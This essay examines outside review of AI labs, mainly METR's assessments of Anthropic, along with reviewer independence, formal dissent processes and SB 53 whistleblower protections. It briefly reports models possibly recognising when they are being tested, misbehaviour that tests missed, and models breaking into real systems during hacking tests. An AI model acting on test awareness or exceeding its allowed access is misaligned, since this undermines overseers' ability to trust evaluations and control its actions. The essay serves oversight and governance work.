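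The reviewers' dissent is useful even though they accepted the main conclusion. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, the case for safety weakens with each more capable model, and last year's reassurance won't carry over. An insider might have made the same point, but readers would probably never have heard it.

METR had made similar criticisms before. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might know when it was being tested, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In May, METR (2026) wrote that another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that automates research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"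 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk but might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The same staff who had missed the fourth incident found it when they had to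 show their files to someone else, so detection improved without any change in staff.

There is less evidence that labs act on outside reviews. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report between METR's two reviews of it, but revising a report is easier than delaying a model. None of the reviews could have stopped the release of the model it assessed. The Opus 4.6 review came after the model had been in public use for weeks, and METR said it would have been less confident without that experience. The October and November reviews covered models from July.

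### Can a reviewer criticize the company that lets it in?

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or cut any part of the text, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after the company's comments but kept their conclusions. They had worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they couldn't search Anthropic's files for problems the report hadn't mentioned.

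Anthropic has since offered much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now have company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their findings, although EconoTimes notes that the company can require them to remove some sensitive information.

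That power mattered within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, and METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

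The redactions matter more in this field than in accounting, which has settled rules for checking a claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned against talk of "verifying" safety before anyone has agreed on how to measure it. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same evidence, but nobody will find out if only one of them may see it.

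A lab can influence a reviewer who worries about being invited back, even without a veto or redactions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, offers no solution to this problem. He also objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating a job with a company while reviewing it.

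METR's published criticism suggests that this pressure hasn't silenced it, but the criticism doesn't show how much harsher the reviews would have been if Anthropic had no say over access. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring labs to admit reviewers and by choosing which ones. Without a regulator, a lab could sign a multi-year contract with a reviewer and give up the right to cancel it over a critical finding.

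### Are the outsiders really outsiders?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is far too close to Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges adds that METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Some of the essay's claims about METR's other funding sources are guesses, as Gyges partly admits.

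Friendship with lab employees could make a reviewer reluctant to publish a harsh finding. METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in public that Anthropic's arguments were weak, which counts against the strongest version of this worry. Shared background is a different problem, because an honest reviewer can still miss what their friends miss. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but selling shares doesn't change how an evaluator learned to test models.

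The big gain from adding an outside reviewer depends on that person's errors being independent of the lab's, and nobody has published a measurement of this for METR. A lab could measure it by testing METR's staff and its own on the same planted flaws. It could also use reviewers from several professions. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Someone from SecureBio seems more likely than another model evaluator to notice that a biology test contains the wrong questions.

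Experience inside a lab helps a reviewer know where to look, so hiring only people with no ties to the labs would go too far. Pairing a reviewer who has that experience with one who doesn't seems better than having two of either kind. The number of reviewers also matters. With six METR staff at a company of 5,300, there is one for roughly every 880 employees, so they can investigate a few questions well but can't watch everything.

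### A formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a process for staff who disagree with a decision on professional grounds. Under its Management Directive 10.159, a "differing professional opinion" goes through these steps:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter with a supervisor first.
2. If that fails, the employee files a written statement of the agency's position, their own view, and what could happen if the agency ignores it.
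3. A programme manager checks that the filing qualifies and sends it to the senior manager responsible for that area.
4. That manager appoints a small panel to review it, including someone from a list of names the employee has suggested.
5. The panel interviews the employee, agrees on a summary of the concerns, investigates and writes a report with recommendations.
6. The senior manager makes a decision and explains it to the employee in writing.
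7. The employee can appeal to a top official, and can ask the agency to publish the documents.

The process requires someone to answer, which an email to an executive does not. Letting the employee choose a panel member also helps in a specialised field, where the only people qualified to judge the objection might otherwise be those who have already rejected it. The written summary makes it harder for managers to refute a weaker argument than the one the employee made.

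It doesn't guarantee that the dissenter will prevail. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used it in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut until its owner showed that equipment could withstand newly understood earthquake risks. In 2014 the NRC rejected his filing and then his appeal. Whoever was right, outsiders could read the arguments, whereas at most labs they would know only that an inspector had left.

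A lab would have to run this process faster than the NRC, whose cases can take months. By then, a model might be two versions old. The lab could promise to convene a panel within 24 hours and give a written answer within five working days, and hold the release until it answers if the panel thinks the objection might be right. If a team filed four groundless objections a year, they would delay releases by at most 20 working days in total, which managers can weigh against the harm a dangerous model could do.

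No controlled study seems to show that such a process prevents accidents. The case for it comes mainly from disasters such as Challenger, in which decision-makers didn't act on warnings.

### What the law protects

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish some of its staff for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules.

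Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who reports through it and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This heavy burden gives managers a reason to document their decisions carefully.

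But the protections have large gaps. They apply to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who hears something alarming may not qualify. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The omission of evaluators matters because OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 was partly over contacts with evaluators. Other laws may protect some of these disclosures, but an employee would need a lawyer to find out.

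The threshold for protection is also high. A tester who thinks a biology score is too low because the model got only one try may not have reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe. They would be in a stronger position if the lab had promised repeated tries in its published safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. So a lab can widen its staff's protection by making the promises in its framework specific.

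Company whistleblowing policies scored poorly in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025. The index reported that only OpenAI, of seven companies, had published its full policy, and that it did so after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. The scores predate SB 53 and measure how open companies are about their policies more than whether the policies work.

A better score would use outcomes. A lab could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later. It shouldn't break these figures down by team, because even an anonymous report from a small team may be traceable.

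### Three posts to fill

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a safety team has 27 staff and three vacancies. Outsiders plant 60 serious flaws in old test reports. The staff notice 48 of the flaws and raise 36, and managers act on 18. Four finalists for the vacancies then review the same reports in a paid trial.

| Candidate | Caught, out of all 60 | Caught, out of the 12 the team missed |
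|---|---|---|
| Evaluation researcher | 44 | 2 (flaws 1 and 2) |
| Security engineer A | 35 | 6 (flaws 3 to 8) |
| Security engineer B | 33 | 5 (flaws 3 to 7) |
| Virologist | 26 | 3 (flaws 9 to 11) |

Hiring the three best overall scorers would cover eight of the 12 missed flaws. Hiring the three who individually caught the most of those flaws would cover nine, because engineer B found nothing that engineer A hadn't. The best group is the researcher, engineer A and the virologist, who together cover 11. The lab should therefore compare groups of candidates, but it should not read much into small differences, since one lucky catch could change the ranking.

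Choosing well among the candidates still achieves surprisingly little here. If staff still raise 75% of the flaws they notice and managers still act on half of those, the best three reviewers increase the number of fixed flaws from 18 to about 22, compared with 21 for the three top scorers.

Many more flaws go unfixed at uptake, when managers reject objections. Suppose they do so mostly because nobody has time to rerun the test. The lab could hire engineer A and the virologist, and use the third post for an engineer who investigates every objection. If that raised uptake from 50% to 70%, the lab would fix about 30 flaws. The 70% is a guess, but this plan would fix more flaws than hiring the third reviewer even if uptake rose only to 52%.

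If managers reject objections because of the launch date, hiring another engineer won't help. The lab would do better to fill all three posts with reviewers and adopt a rule that holds a release until someone answers the objection. With uptake at 70%, that would fix about 31 flaws. But the rule works only if the chief executive accepts it. A team leader who can't get that agreement should probably say so in writing before hiring anyone.

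If the lab already responded well to concerns but staff raised only a third of the problems they noticed, the money would be better spent on a protected channel and an outside reviewer. Before choosing, the lab should ask people privately why they kept quiet, because a channel won't help someone who thought the flaw was trivial.

The virologist also has to review the right tests. If the lab picked five reviewers at random from the 30 for each test, the virologist would see about one test in six. The lab should instead assign the virologist to every biology test and leave other tests to colleagues. It should also make sure somebody senior listens, because a newcomer with an unfamiliar background and the lowest overall score is easy to ignore.

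### How each remedy fails

| Remedy | How it can fail | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Different hires | They pick up the team's habits | In repeated trials, they start missing the same planted flaws as everyone else |
| Different hires | Colleagues discount them | Managers act on a smaller share of their objections, including correct ones |
| Outside reviewers | They fear losing access | Drafts are much harsher than the published versions |
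| Outside reviewers | They share the lab's assumptions | They miss the flaws that the lab's own staff missed |
| Outside reviewers | They arrive too late | Reviews appear after the release |
| Protected channels | Staff don't trust them | Nobody files a report, but anonymous surveys show serious worry |
| Protected channels | Managers answer without acting | Nearly every case closes with no change, including some that later prove right |
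| Protected channels | Reports reveal who wrote them | People who filed reports lose responsibilities or leave |

Most of these signs take a year or more to appear, and several must be compared with results from before the change. A lab should run its planted-flaw trial and staff survey before it hires anyone or opens a channel, then repeat both afterward, using new flaws in the trial. It should also keep the drafts of outside reviews, because a reviewer who softened a finding is unlikely to mention it.
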